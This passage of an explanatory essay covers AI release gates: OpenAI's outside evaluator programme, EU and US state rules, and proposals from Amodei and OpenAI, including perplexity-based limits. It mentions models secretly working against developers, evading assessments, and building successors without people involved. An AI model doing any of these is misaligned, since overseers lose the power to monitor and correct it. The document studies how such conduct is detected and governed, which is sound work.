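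In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. The programme that began in November is narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each organisation's role. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers, and METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

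Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims suit a gate because evidence can contradict them. One confirmed attempt during internal use would refute the third, but showing that no attempt has occurred is much harder because a successful one might leave no trace.

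The terms give Apollo some independence. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

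Much of the criticism concerns conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

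The restriction matters because test results and official paperwork can omit doubts, as they did in the GPT-4o and Challenger cases. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect its secrets, but it could do so by limiting what assessors publish instead of whom they talk to.

Even with full access, the assessors would fill only one of the pharmacy's five roles, that of reviewing evidence. OpenAI's leadership still decides on release.

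### What the EU and US states require

The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring a release gate. Developers who sign it must define measurable tiers for each major risk, based on what a model can do, and include at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in their tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. If the risk isn't acceptable, they may not release the model.

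Each developer still chooses its own tiers and defines "acceptable" for itself. The highest cyber tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has the same wording as the Critical threshold that Astra met, so OpenAI needs a fourth tier for Astra to satisfy the code. That tier would have to describe a capability beyond autonomous attacks on well-defended systems.

For their most capable models, developers must also update their safety reports at least every six months. OpenAI lists the exemptions: the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The first exemption would be risky on its own, because an unchanged model can become more dangerous when people find new attacks. But a separate rule requires an update whenever developers have reason to believe that their justification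 no longer holds. The exemption for a planned release can also be unreliable, because the release may not happen, as was the case with GPT-6.1 Astra.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

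California's law mainly turns a company's own promises into legal duties. It doesn't set a maximum risk or require the state to approve releases. This is useful because a company can no longer quietly ignore its framework, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A developer can be caught breaking a promise of "at most 0.1%" if the figure turns out to be 0.2%, but it can nearly always argue that it had "appropriate safeguards". The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also tiny for a company like Anthropic, which investors value at about $1.3 trillion.

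California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. No court has tested these allegations yet.

### Proposals for legal thresholds

Amodei wants laws that go further. Under the principles in his November essay, companies would have to assess risks before both internal use and release. Government agencies or authorised third parties would test models and could block those with unacceptable risks. Regulators could also stop the training or release of any model that passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards, which would be a hard gate with a decision owner outside the company.

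NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes the idea as a system of checkpoints, where a model has to show specific safety properties before it can advance. Unlike with an open-ended pause, a developer knows what it has to do to continue. The checkpoints work only if tests for those properties exist, and Amodei himself expects powerful models to evade some assessments.

He also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to prevent models from developing their own successors without human involvement. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days is less than a quarter of that. In OpenAI's example of Critical self-improvement, a new generation takes four weeks. Adding a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to six weeks, and adding 90 days would lengthen it to about 17, close to the 20 weeks a generation took in 2024. Mowshowitz is unimpressed by the whole approach and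 argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the standards Anthropic holds up as an example for the industry are "woefully inadequate".

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal within hours of Amodei's essay. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model exceeds each limit. The Greek technology site InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας* (2026), notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

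OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely pieces, so lower is better. The measure is practical for a regulator because it takes little compute, changes smoothly as models improve, and doesn't depend on whether a model cheats on a task.

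But results from different companies are hard to compare, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes. One reason is that models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, e^−600. If one divides it into 200 pieces and the other into 250, their perplexities are e^3 (about 20) and e^2.4 (about 11), although both predicted the passage equally well. A regulator could correct for this by calculating the result per character, but it would also need a test text that neither model had seen in training.

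Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from letting a model reason step by step. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, and a developer could stay within a legal limit while making its model much more dangerous. OpenAI has published the scores of its models over time, but it calculated them with internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

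Like other proxies, perplexity may help show when a model needs closer examination, but it is a poor basis for clearing one. For the first limit, OpenAI proposes criteria that focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which it says gets harder as models become more capable. These criteria are more closely tied to the harm than perplexity is. A regulator would still have to decide how much unmonitored behaviour to allow, how many cases to test, and who may grant an exception.
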